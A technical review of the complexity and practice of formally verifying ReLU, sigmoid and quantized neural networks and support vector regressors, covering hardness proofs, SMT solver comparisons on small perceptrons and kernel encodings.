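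*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometry to build an algorithm. The algorithm lists the regions of the first layer, splits each one along the switching boundaries of the next layer, and uses linear programming to discard the parts that are empty or flat. After the last hidden layer, the network is linear on every remaining region, so solving one linear program for each pair of region and output inequality decides the property. With n neurons per layer, d inputs and ℓ layers including the output layer, the running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial.

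For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, counting regions in this way lowers the maximum number of patterns from 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰, to about 10³⁸. That is still far too many to list, so an SMT solver has to use bounds and learned clauses that each eliminate many patterns at once. The solver may also explore combinations of states that no input produces, which the region count excludes, before the theory solver finds the contradiction.

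### Few inputs, few layers or no ReLUs

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the enumeration takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs d. A better algorithm might have a running time such as 2^d·n³, where the exponent of n doesn't depend on d. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives such an algorithm for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the number of neurons.

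Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour, in a graph whose nodes have k colours, so that all the chosen nodes are connected to one another. The network needs only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. For every node, three ReLUs form a narrow spike that adds up to 1 to the output when the input is close to the node's number. For every edge, another spike adds up to 1 when two inputs have the right sum.

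The nodes must be numbered so that each sum of two node numbers comes from only one pair. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 1, 2 and 3 do not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. With k colours, the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 only if every two selected nodes are joined by an edge. For ten colours, the target is 55, from ten node spikes and 45 edge spikes.

The conclusion assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, so plain enumeration of regions is essentially optimal in the worst case. Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Enumeration is therefore guaranteed to run in polynomial time only if the network has both few inputs and few layers.

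*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a network without ReLUs or other activation functions computes one linear map plus a constant. If the weights are known constants, the usual verification questions therefore reduce to linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. If each weight may vary within a tolerance, the formula multiplies unknown weights of one layer by unknown weights of the next. The paper proves that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, however small the tolerance.

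### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function problem

For networks with smooth activation functions, it is not known whether a complete verifier can exist. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. No one knows whether this still holds when the exponential function is added, a question that has been open since the 1950s and is known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Adding sine as well makes the theory undecidable, because the zeros of sine can be used to define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

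The obstacle with exponentials is telling when a network's largest output exactly equals the limit in the property. A computer can calculate exponentials to any number of digits, so if the two values differ, enough digits will eventually show which is larger. If they are equal, no number of digits can prove it, and nobody knows a general method for recognising such equalities.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that Tarski's problem is equivalent to verifying networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm for either problem could be used to solve the other.

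One direction is simple, because formulas with exponentials can express the sigmoid, as in its SMT-LIB encoding, and also tanh and NLReLU. The other direction is harder, because networks only multiply by constants, whereas Tarski's problem includes products of two unknowns. Isac and colleagues obtain these products from logarithms, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. For x between 0 and 1, they combine the inverses of two activation functions with the third:

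sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

A formula can express an inverse by introducing an unknown a and requiring sigmoid(a) = x. This direction of the proof needs NLReLU, so the proof does not establish that verifying networks with only sigmoids is as hard as Tarski's problem. It may be easier. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer. The same decidability question applies to Gaussian support vector regressors because they use exponentials.

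The problem becomes decidable again if the solver may be wrong by a small, stated amount δ. The solver then answers either "unsat", which still proves the property, or "δ-sat", which means only that a solution exists after every constraint has been loosened by δ. It can divide a bounded input region into boxes and compute an interval for the output on each. It discards a box if the interval rules out a violation, and otherwise divides it further. Because the function is continuous, the intervals eventually become narrower than δ. Any remaining box then satisfies the loosened formula, so the process always ends.

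The two-neuron network with sigmoids, whose true maximum is about 1.2449, shows how this can leave a property undecided. With δ = 0.001, the solver must return "unsat" for the property y ≤ 1.3, which is a full proof. The property y ≤ 1.2455 also holds, but the network's output can exceed 1.2445, so the solver may return "δ-sat", which doesn't establish whether the property is true. A smaller δ would settle this case, but no positive δ is guaranteed to do so when the limit equals the maximum.

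A process that is guaranteed to end can still be slow. Cutting each of nine inputs into 100 parts, for example, gives 10¹⁸ boxes. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a network's output reaches a given value, with a tolerance of ε, is NP-complete for activation functions with bounded slope, including the sigmoid. They show how to reduce any property made of linear inequalities to this question, so that the tolerance applies only to the final output. If a solver instead allows an error at every neuron, the weights can magnify it. A weight of 10, for example, turns an error of 0.001 into 0.01.

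### Networks in fixed-width integers

Many deployed networks use fixed-width integers, such as 8-bit ones, instead of real numbers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, rounds the result and clips it to the permitted range. The number of possible inputs is finite, so the problem is decidable. But Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, prove that verifying these networks exactly is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

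ReLU networks are manageable because the graph of the ReLU function consists of two straight pieces. Rounding turns that graph into a staircase whose number of steps doubles with each additional bit, so methods based on linear programming lose their advantage.

The hardness proof exploits the individual bits. It starts from logical formulas with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", such as

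for all x there exists y such that x ≠ y.

This statement is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. Henzinger and colleagues represent each variable by a neuron that holds one bit for every case of the "for all" variables. Here the two cases are x = 0 and x = 1, so x is the constant 01 and y is a free two-bit input. The output condition requires x and y to differ in both positions. The input y = 10 meets this condition, which proves the statement. If the order is "there exists y such that for all x", y has to be the same in both cases, so it must be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false.

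With k "for all" variables, each neuron needs 2^k bits. The description of the network stays short only because it gives this width as a number. Writing 64 takes seven binary digits, for example, while a 64-bit neuron holds 64 separate cases. The result also relies on output conditions that operate on whole bit vectors, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions can express more than the linear inequalities most properties use.

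They think the theorem partly explains why tools for quantized networks lag behind tools for real-valued ones. That explanation is weak for the networks engineers deploy, because an 8-bit neuron has room for only three "for all" variables. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of bytes, and a program can check it by running the network and evaluating the condition. The problem is then in NP, like its real-valued counterpart, so the gap between the tools must come largely from the staircases and the amount of computation that bit-level arithmetic requires.

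### Worst cases and trained networks

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every network. It doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took seconds per image on a digit classifier whose open ReLUs allow about 10³⁶ on/off combinations for a typical image. The hardness proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode logic problems, and training chooses weights for a different purpose.

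Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that the hardness of verification does not always depend on exact weights. The construction by Sälzer and Lange does depend on them, because y has to equal n/2 exactly and a slight change to one weight can spoil this. If every hard network were this fragile, a little random noise on the weights would make verification easy.

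His proof uses 3-SAT formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. He translates a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. The maximum is therefore m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most m/3 − m/30 otherwise. A threshold halfway between the two leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. Noise on all the weights also shifts the output by an amount proportional to m, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, the shift is almost always smaller than the margin, and the answer to the verification question then stays the same.

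Therefore, no exact verifier has polynomial expected time on every network with such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. This result comes from a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian made substantial use of language models in exploring the proof, so it carries less weight than the older theorems until other researchers have checked it. He also notes that the theorem still assumes the worst underlying network an adversary can choose and does not predict running times on trained networks.

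The theorems do not rule out fast methods for special classes either. Soltanalian lists possible exceptions, including monotone networks, a fixed number of inputs, few undecided neurons and margins that arise from training. Monotone networks can be very easy to verify. If all the weights are non-negative, raising an input never lowers the output, so running the network once at the upper corner of a box gives the largest output over that box.

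Froese and colleagues give a less obvious example, networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative. The first layer's weights can have either sign, and the output is a convex function of the inputs. For these networks, they can compute in polynomial time the maximum rate at which the output changes when one input changes. When all d inputs can change at once, as in local robustness, their computation takes 2^d times a polynomial. Both problems are NP-hard for general ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer.

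## Comparisons of general-purpose solvers on perceptrons

Researchers have measured how long general-purpose solvers take on particular trained networks, because complexity theory does not predict this. They give the solvers trained perceptrons and record which properties the solvers prove or refute within a time limit. The networks are small, and most of the proofs are for networks with fewer than a hundred hidden neurons.

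### The robot arm of 2010

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a sigmoid network with three hidden neurons, which predicted the hand position of the Unimate PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. They trained the network in 0.64 seconds on 141 examples from a simulator. It was good by the usual standards of machine learning. When they left out each example in turn and predicted it from the others, the root mean square error was 0.024 metres and the largest error was 0.123 metres.

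All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the property to prove was that the prediction stays within that range, whatever the joint angles. The network did not have this property. The limit was then widened until NeVer found a proof, and narrowed again to find the tightest limit that NeVer could still prove.

| Limit (metres) | Result | Refinement rounds | Total seconds | Seconds in HySAT |
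|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.350 | counterexample | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| 0.450 | counterexample | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| 0.550 | counterexample | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| 0.575 | proved | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| 0.600 | proved | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 0.650 | proved | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The network's most extreme output therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.575 metres from the centre, and these two limits took the longest to check. When the limit is just above the extreme, NeVer needs narrow boxes to complete a proof. When it is just below, real violations exist only in a small part of the input domain. The boxes allow apparent violations in a larger part, so HySAT can return many false alarms before it finds a real violation.

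In the first false alarm at the 0.575 limit, the network predicted 0.484 metres for a combination of joint angles where the simulator gave 0.17. This error of 0.31 metres is about two and a half times the largest one Pulina and Tacchella had seen in cross-validation.

They used such points to repair the network. After they added this one to the training set, with the simulator's output, and retrained the network, NeVer could prove a limit of 0.4 metres. As a control, they trained ten networks, each with one randomly chosen extra example, and the tightest limits ranged from 0.47 to 0.6 metres. Adding a second point from the solver lowered the limit to 0.355 metres, almost the range they had originally wanted.

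Most applications have no simulator to supply the right answer, so Pulina and Tacchella also tried labelling each new point with the network's own output. NeVer then proved a limit of 0.45 metres in 3.1 seconds, including retraining. The researchers had no theoretical explanation for why this works. But adding a single example sometimes produced a network for which NeVer could no longer prove a limit it had proved before.

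### More solvers and up to twenty neurons

After a first comparison of solvers in 2011, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) published a more extensive one and called the verification of perceptrons an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers. According to Leofante and colleagues, who include both of them, the 2012 study covered conditions restricted to part of the domain and global sensitivity, in addition to output bounds over the whole domain. Global sensitivity is how strongly the output can react to an input change anywhere in the domain.

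Urban and Miné report that the networks had up to 20 hidden neurons and that Yices seemed the best of the solvers. They add that scalability remained a problem, which is unsurprising because 20 sigmoids would have up to 10²⁰ combinations of boxes, even with the widest boxes of the 2010 study.

### Two networks in one formula

An engineer who compresses a network to fit a small device may want a proof that the smaller network behaves like the original. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* encodes both networks in one formula for Z3. The networks share input variables, and the formula requires their outputs to differ. If the formula has no solution, the networks are equivalent.

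Two neural networks can be compared under four definitions of equivalence. Strict equivalence fails if any output differs at all. Two looser versions fail only if the differences add up to a stated amount, or if a single output differs by a stated amount. The fourth, for classifiers, requires only that both networks always choose the same class. The researchers tried all four on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit for each comparison of two different networks.

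The first comparisons were between networks and exact copies of themselves, which Z3 always found equivalent. These runs had no ten-minute limit. For a digit classifier with ten hidden neurons, each check took about 2.5 seconds. The largest classifier, with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and about 5.6 million parameters, took roughly 25 minutes. These are by far the largest networks in any of the comparisons, but the results are little help in judging how well Z3 handles verification. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which would be impossible if Z3 had to try many combinations of ReLU states. Presumably it detected that both halves of the formula contained the same expressions and did not need to reason about the ReLUs.

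Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers took the digit classifier with ten hidden neurons and changed one of its 7,960 parameters at random. Z3 could prove in 30 seconds that no output changed by 10 or more, but it ran out of time when checking whether the class ever changed. With two parameters changed, it ran out of time on every question. A person could answer some of these questions with a short calculation. The changes were between a millionth and a tenth, and each pixel is between 0 and 1, so changing one first-layer weight shifts a neuron's input by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so two such changes could move an output by 10 only if the weights leading to that output were around 50 or more, which would be very unusual in such a network. The plain encoding doesn't directly state how a neuron in the original network is related to its copy in the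 changed one, so Z3 had to search for the proof among combinations of ReLU states.

Separately trained networks gave Z3 a more ordinary task. The researchers trained pairs of networks to detect whether a string of ten bits contains at least three consecutive ones. One network in each pair had a single hidden layer and the other had two. Strict equivalence failed within about a second for every pair. The other results were:

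| ReLUs in both networks | Differences sum to 5 or more | One output differs by 10 or more | Chosen class differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | impossible, 35 s | impossible, 48 s | possible, 0.23 s |
| 40 | possible, 0.2 s | impossible, 157 s | possible, 0.4 s |
| 65 | impossible, 385 s | impossible, 531 s | impossible, 182 s |
| 90 | possible, 245 s | timeout | possible, 86 s |
| 160 | timeout | out of memory | possible, 240 s |
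| 230 | timeout | out of memory | possible, 450 s |
| 300 | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| 420 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

"Impossible" means that Z3 proved the networks equivalent in that sense. It completed no such proof with more than 65 ReLUs. The researchers note that counterexamples were usually quicker to find, since the solver can stop at the first one. Finding them also took longer in larger networks, and for the class comparison the time rose from a fraction of a second to seven and a half minutes.

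The ten-bit task also shows how poorly this method can suit a problem. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so if no other inputs matter, a program could run both networks on all of them and answer the question almost immediately.

For pairs of digit classifiers, Z3 found counterexamples within two minutes in almost every case, even with 600 ReLUs in the formula. In one run, Z3 ran out of memory. The property was easy to refute because any combination of 784 pixel values counts as an input, and there is little reason to expect two separately trained networks to agree on images that look nothing like digits. An engineer could not use such counterexamples to determine whether one classifier can safely replace the other.

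The last case was a steering controller for keeping a car in its lane, with six inputs and one output. The researchers compared versions of one network after 30, 35 and 40 passes through the training data. Z3 took two seconds to find that the versions were not identical, but it could not determine within ten minutes whether their steering angles ever differed by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The steering formula had about 18,000 internal variables, compared with about 712,000 for the largest pair of digit classifiers. Formula size is therefore a poor predictor of solving time unless the answers are of the same kind.

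### Four solvers on an electric motor

In *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) investigated the use of SMT solvers on computer vision networks. That same year, they also compared MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices 2 on networks for an electric motor, to find out how much solvers had improved since the 2012 comparison.

The data came from 185 hours of sensor recordings on a test bench. Each network took nine measurements, including voltages, currents and the motor's speed, and predicted the torque and two temperatures inside the motor. Three of the five network sizes had one hidden layer, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The other two had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 neurons or 32 and 16. The researchers trained each size with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, for 15 networks in total.

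The comparison used six local robustness queries for each network. Each input could move by at most ε = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and each output had to stay within δ = 0.1 or δ = 1 of its reference value. All 90 queries ran with default settings and a limit of one hour each. Z3 and Yices do not support the exponential function, so they ran only on the 30 ReLU queries.

MathSAT and cvc5 each settled 29 of the ReLU queries, and Z3 and Yices each settled 26. All four failed on the network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons at ε = 0.1 and δ = 1. The researchers concluded that MathSAT and cvc5 suit the task best, though Z3 and Yices were often faster on the queries they did settle. For one query about the 64-neuron network, Yices found a counterexample in 0.04 seconds, while MathSAT took 536 seconds. For a query about the network with 32 and 16 neurons, MathSAT completed the proof in 0.18 seconds, while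 Yices took 541 seconds. In practice, running several solvers at once and taking the first answer would work better than choosing one from a ranking.

The counterexamples are somewhat suspicious. All 15 ReLU queries with δ = 0.1 had one, even at ε = 0.001, where some output would have to change by at least 100 times as much as any input. That is hard to reconcile with networks whose root mean square error was below 0.02 on data scaled from 0 to 1. Perhaps the reference values in the queries were not the networks' own outputs at the reference inputs. A solver could then return almost any input as a counterexample, and its short solving time would be weak evidence of how quickly it solves robustness queries in general.

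Of the 15 ReLU queries with δ = 1, none that a solver settled had a counterexample. Because δ = 1 is as large as the full output scale, these proofs rule out only very large errors. They are still the more useful half of the data because they show how long the solvers take to complete a proof.

Exponentials were much harder. MathSAT settled 7 of the 60 sigmoid and tanh queries, and cvc5 settled none. All seven were proofs about sigmoid networks with δ = 1:

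| Hidden neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 s | 1.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 16 and 8 | 209 s | 54 s | 796 s |
| 32 | 1,475 s | timeout | timeout |

With 16 neurons and ε = 0.1, the sigmoid proof took 6.1 seconds and the corresponding ReLU proof took 4.6. With 32 neurons and ε = 0.001, the sigmoid proof took about 33,000 times as long as the ReLU proof. This jump is surprising because the box around the input is tiny, and a sigmoid is almost a straight line over such a short distance. A person could replace each sigmoid with a narrow band around a line and prove the property from those bands. MathSAT apparently did not find such a proof quickly.

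The solver never returned a counterexample for these networks. One possible reason is that a counterexample involves exact values of exponentials, which are irrational when the exponent is a non-zero fraction, so a solver cannot write them as fractions and check them in the usual way. To prove that no counterexample exists, it needs only upper and lower bounds on the exponential.

The choice of formula may have contributed to the complete failure on tanh. The researchers defined it as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which contains two different exponentials for each neuron, while the equivalent expression 2/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1 contains only one. They tested only the first definition, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from tanh itself and how much from the formula.

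### What makes a query slow

The 14 ReLU proofs in the motor study give the clearest view of how the input region and the network's size affect solving time. These are MathSAT's times for δ = 1:

| Hidden neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 4.6 s |
| 16 and 8 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s | 5.1 s |
| 32 | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 183 s |
| 32 and 16 | 0.18 s | 20 s | timeout |
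| 64 | 0.07 s | 8.4 s | 2,891 s |

The size of the input region affects solving time the most. In the smallest boxes, even the 64-neuron network takes less than a tenth of a second, because few of its ReLUs can change state within the box. Making each side of the box 100 times longer increases the time by a factor of about 40,000. The other three solvers also slow down sharply on this network, and Z3 and Yices time out in the largest box.

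Even that box covers only about one two-millionth of the domain. If MathSAT took as long on every box of that size, a proof for the whole domain would take about 180 years on one processor. A solver might do better by handling larger regions at once, but the study's time limit gives no reason to expect it to finish within hours.

Width also affects solving time, but only in the larger boxes. At ε = 0.1, the time rises from 4.6 to 183 to 2,891 seconds as a single hidden layer grows from 16 to 32 to 64 neurons. Over the same range, the maximum number of activation patterns for nine inputs rises from about 51,000 to 43 million to 33 billion. The solving time grows much more slowly than this maximum, so either MathSAT is ruling out many patterns at once or most patterns do not occur inside the box.

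The effect of depth is less clear. Adding a second layer of 8 neurons to the 16-neuron network hardly changed MathSAT's time. But its proof for the 32-neuron network took three minutes, and it timed out when a second layer of 16 neurons was added. The network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons was also harder than the one with a single layer of 64, although it had fewer neurons. This is consistent with depth making proofs harder, but it is only one comparison, and the two networks also differ in their weights. The researchers found no clear indication of whether the number of neurons or the number of layers matters more.

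Results from individual queries can mislead. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, Z3 did not settle the 16-neuron network within an hour, but it settled the larger network, with layers of 16 and 8 neurons, in 1.1 seconds. Network size doesn't explain this difference. A solver makes many arbitrary choices about which case to try first, and an unlucky choice can add hours to the run. Measuring the effect of depth would require training many networks of each shape, posing queries at many input points and repeating each run with different random seeds. The motor study has one network and one query for each combination of settings.

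On the robot arm, HySAT was much faster when the property was further from being false. Its time fell from 5 seconds to 0.12 when the limit moved from 0.575 to 0.6 metres. A wider margin did not help in the equivalence experiments. If the differences between two networks' outputs always add up to less than 5, no single output can differ by 10, yet Z3 proved the bound of 5 on the sum faster than the bound of 10 on each output for the pairs with 20 and 65 ReLUs. The two formulas express their conditions differently, which may have changed how Z3 searched. The encodings also differ between the two studies. NeVer's boxes have an overshoot that a wide margin can absorb, while Z3 had an exact description of each ReLU and no relaxation that could have settled the question early. The motor study does not isolate the effect of the margin, because changing δ from 0.1 to 1 also changed the answer in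 every pair of queries that the solvers settled.

Times from different studies are not comparable because the hardware differed. Pulina and Tacchella used desktop computers with 4 gigabytes of memory in 2010, the equivalence experiments ran on a laptop with 12 gigabytes, and the motor study used a workstation with 256. The motor study chose its solvers partly on the results of a 2022 competition, and newer versions of those solvers may perform differently.

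These comparisons also don't establish the best that an SMT solver could do. In the motor study, the researchers deliberately left out optimised encodings because they wanted to test the solvers as an ordinary user would find them. In the equivalence experiments, Z3 had bounds on the inputs but none on the neurons. With ε = 0.001, a few lines of interval arithmetic could have fixed the state of many ReLUs before the solver started. Algorithms designed for the structure of a network could achieve much larger gains. Ehlers reports that such an approach performed orders of magnitude better than MathSAT or Yices on the same verification problems.

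## Support vector regressors: the formula and the experiments

None of the solver comparisons on perceptrons included a support vector regressor (SVR). An SVR computes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, with one term for each support vector xᵢ. How hard it is to verify depends mainly on the number of terms and on the kernel k, which determines the kind of arithmetic the solver has to do. An SVR is therefore not necessarily easier to verify than a perceptron, even though it has no layers.

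### What each kernel gives the solver

Support vector regressors with a linear kernel are easy to verify. The encoder adds up the weighted support vectors once, w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, and the formula becomes f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. If each input has its own interval, interval arithmetic is enough to bound the output. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 with both inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum is 4, at (1, 0), and the minimum is −1, at (0, 1). These bounds are exact, so an output limit either holds for all inputs in the intervals or is violated at one of these two points.

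The encoder should add up the support vectors before it computes any bounds. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, point out that each input occurs once per support vector in the original sum but only once after the vectors are added up. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of an input as unrelated, which can make the bounds too wide. For an x between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the true value is always 0.

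With a polynomial kernel, the solver faces polynomial constraints, and repeated inputs do more damage. Ranzato and Zanella's example is a classifier with two inputs and four support vectors, which chooses between two classes by the sign of

D(x) = 0.000536(8x₁ + 7x₂)² − 0.00378(10x₁ − 4x₂)² − 0.000923(8x₁ + x₂)² + 0.00417(9x₁ − 5x₂)² + 3.33.

They ask whether D stays positive for x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Bounding the four squares separately puts D between −9.2 and 12.7, which leaves the question open. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives approximately

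D(x) = 3.33 − 0.065x₁² − 0.028x₁x₂ + 0.069x₂².

Interval arithmetic on this form puts D between about 0.7 and 2.6, so it is always positive.

The length of the expanded form depends on the number of inputs d and the degree p, not on the number of support vectors, because there are C(d + p, p) possible monomials. Nine inputs at degree 3 give 220 of them, while the 784 pixels of a small image give 308,505 even at degree 2. When the expansion gets too long, the encoder can instead define zᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + c, which is linear, and write one power zᵢᵖ for each support vector.

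A Gaussian kernel gives one exponential of a squared distance per support vector, and no expansion merges them into a fixed number of terms. The smallest interesting case has one input, support vectors at 0 and 0.5, weights 2 and −2, γ = 1 and b = 0:

f(x) = 2exp(−x²) − 2exp(−(x − 0.5)²).

Suppose the property is that f(x) is at least −1.15 for every x between 0 and 1. In SMT-LIB, for a solver that accepts `exp`, the search for a counterexample is:

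```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const k1 Real)
(declare-const k2 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (= k1 (exp (- (* x x)))))
(assert (= k2 (exp (- (* (- x 0.5) (- x 0.5))))))
(assert (< (- (* 2.0 k1) (* 2.0 k2)) (- 1.15)))
(check-sat)
```

With more inputs, each squared distance contains one square per input, so 1,000 support vectors and nine inputs lead to 9,000 squares. The encoder can avoid most of them with the identity

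‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + ‖xᵢ‖².

The first term is the same for every support vector, so a single new variable q = ‖x‖² makes every exponent linear in q and x. The formula then has only nine squares, but it still has all 1,000 exponentials, and no known algorithm can decide every formula that contains exponentials.

### Pieces of the input domain instead of ReLU states

The Gaussian formula is the same expression at every input, so the solver can't work through a finite list of linear cases as it can for a ReLU network. It can instead divide the input domain into pieces and bound the kernels on each piece.

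On the whole interval from 0 to 1, the term 2exp(−x²) is never below 0.736 and the term 2exp(−(x − 0.5)²) is never above 2. Subtracting gives f(x) ≥ −1.264, which fails to prove the limit of −1.15. The bound is too low because it combines the value of one kernel at x = 1 with the value of the other at x = 0.5. Halving every piece on which the bound fails leads to a proof:

| Piece | Lowest 2exp(−x²) | Highest 2exp(−(x − 0.5)²) | Lower bound on f | Proves −1.15? |
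|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.736 | 2 | −1.264 | no |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.558 | 2 | −0.442 | yes |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.736 | 2 | −1.264 | no |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 1.140 | 2 | −0.860 | yes |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.736 | 1.879 | −1.143 | yes |

The pieces [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] together cover the domain, so the property holds. The true minimum is about −0.82, near x = 0.97, which leaves a margin of 0.33.

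The number of pieces depends on this margin. For a limit of −0.9, the same halving ends with eight pieces, six of them between 0.75 and 1, where f is close to its minimum. If the limit equals the minimum, the halving never ends. The two-neuron ReLU network has at most four cases, whatever the limit is.

The solver needs many more pieces when there are more inputs. Take a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 whose support vector lies at the centre of a box with sides of length 1. With one input, the kernel value varies between 0.78 and 1 inside the box. With nine inputs, it varies between 0.11 and 1, because the squared distances in all nine directions add up. To get the narrower range back, the solver needs boxes a third as wide, and it takes 3⁹ = 19,683 of them to fill the original box. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs even if the solver leaves large pieces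 where the bound already suffices, as the halving does between 0 and 0.5.

### Why the formula grows with the training set

Every training point outside the tube of half-width ε adds a term to an SVR's formula, whereas a neural network's formula does not grow with the training data because an engineer chooses the number of neurons before training.

Noise alone can put many training points outside the tube. Suppose the outputs range from 0 to 1 and the measurements have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even an SVR that recovers the underlying function perfectly then leaves about 32 per cent of the training points outside a tube with ε = 0.1. The formula therefore contains about 3,200 exponentials for 10,000 training points and 32,000 for 100,000. The share outside the tube is 62 per cent with ε = 0.05 and 4.6 per cent with ε = 0.2. A wider tube shortens the formula,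 but training ignores errors of up to ε. Engineers can also remove support vectors by other means, though this may reduce accuracy.

Ranzato and Zanella raise the same concern about classifiers. They note that a verifier has to scale with the number of support vectors, which depends on training sets that easily contain tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

Extra support vectors also loosen the bounds. Training an SVR with a constant term b forces the weights αᵢ to sum to zero, as 2 and −2 do in the example. The positive and negative weights therefore have equal totals in absolute value, and the output is a small difference between two sums that can both be large. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation between them.

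A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. With γ = 1 and C = 1, each of the 3,200 support vectors outside the tube has a weight of 1 or −1. If each of them differs from the given input by 0.3 in all nine components, and every component of the input may move by 0.01, each kernel value lies between 0.421 and 0.469. Adding these ranges as if they were independent gives an output interval about 150 wide, for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. To reduce the width to 0.1 by splitting the input box, the solver would need about 1,500 cuts along each of the nine axes. Any practical method for a large SVR must therefore account for the fact that all the kernels depend on the same x.

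### SMT proofs for support vector regressors

Leofante and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning in physical domains*, used SMT solving to prove bounds on SVR predictions under stated conditions on the inputs. They studied active learning, in which a model requests new training data only where the data would improve it most. This suits robots and other physical systems, which must interact with their surroundings to obtain each sample, without causing damage.

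Active learning makes verification easier for a solver because training on fewer points produces fewer support vectors. However, each new sample changes the weights, so a proof about the old model does not apply to the retrained one. Leofante and Tacchella present their experiments as evidence that the approach is feasible, but feasibility does not establish how many support vectors or inputs a solver can handle.

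They compared the method with Gaussian processes, another family of kernel models, which provide bounds on their predictions without a separate proof. At each input, a Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation, which define a range that probably contains the true value. This range depends on assumptions about the unknown function and the noise. An SMT proof covers every input in a region with certainty, but it concerns only the trained model's output, which may be far from the truth, so an engineer may want both. The mean of a Gaussian process is also a weighted sum of kernel values, usually with a term for every training point, so proving a limit on it over a whole region is at least as hard as for an SVR with the same data.

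*Learning with safety requirements* (Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella, 2016) describes combining SMT solvers with suitable abstractions as the key to guarantees for both perceptrons and support vector machines. For a Gaussian kernel, one can build an abstraction like the boxes NeVer uses for the sigmoid. If the squared distance lies between s and s + p, the kernel value lies between exp(−γ(s + p)) and exp(−γs), and the abstract kernel may take any value in that range.

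Such boxes add case splits to a formula that had none. With K boxes for each of N support vectors, there are up to Kᴺ combinations, although most are impossible because the input point determines its distances to all the support vectors. With nine input variables and 3,200 support vectors, it is better to split the input ranges, because each split narrows the ranges of many kernels at once.

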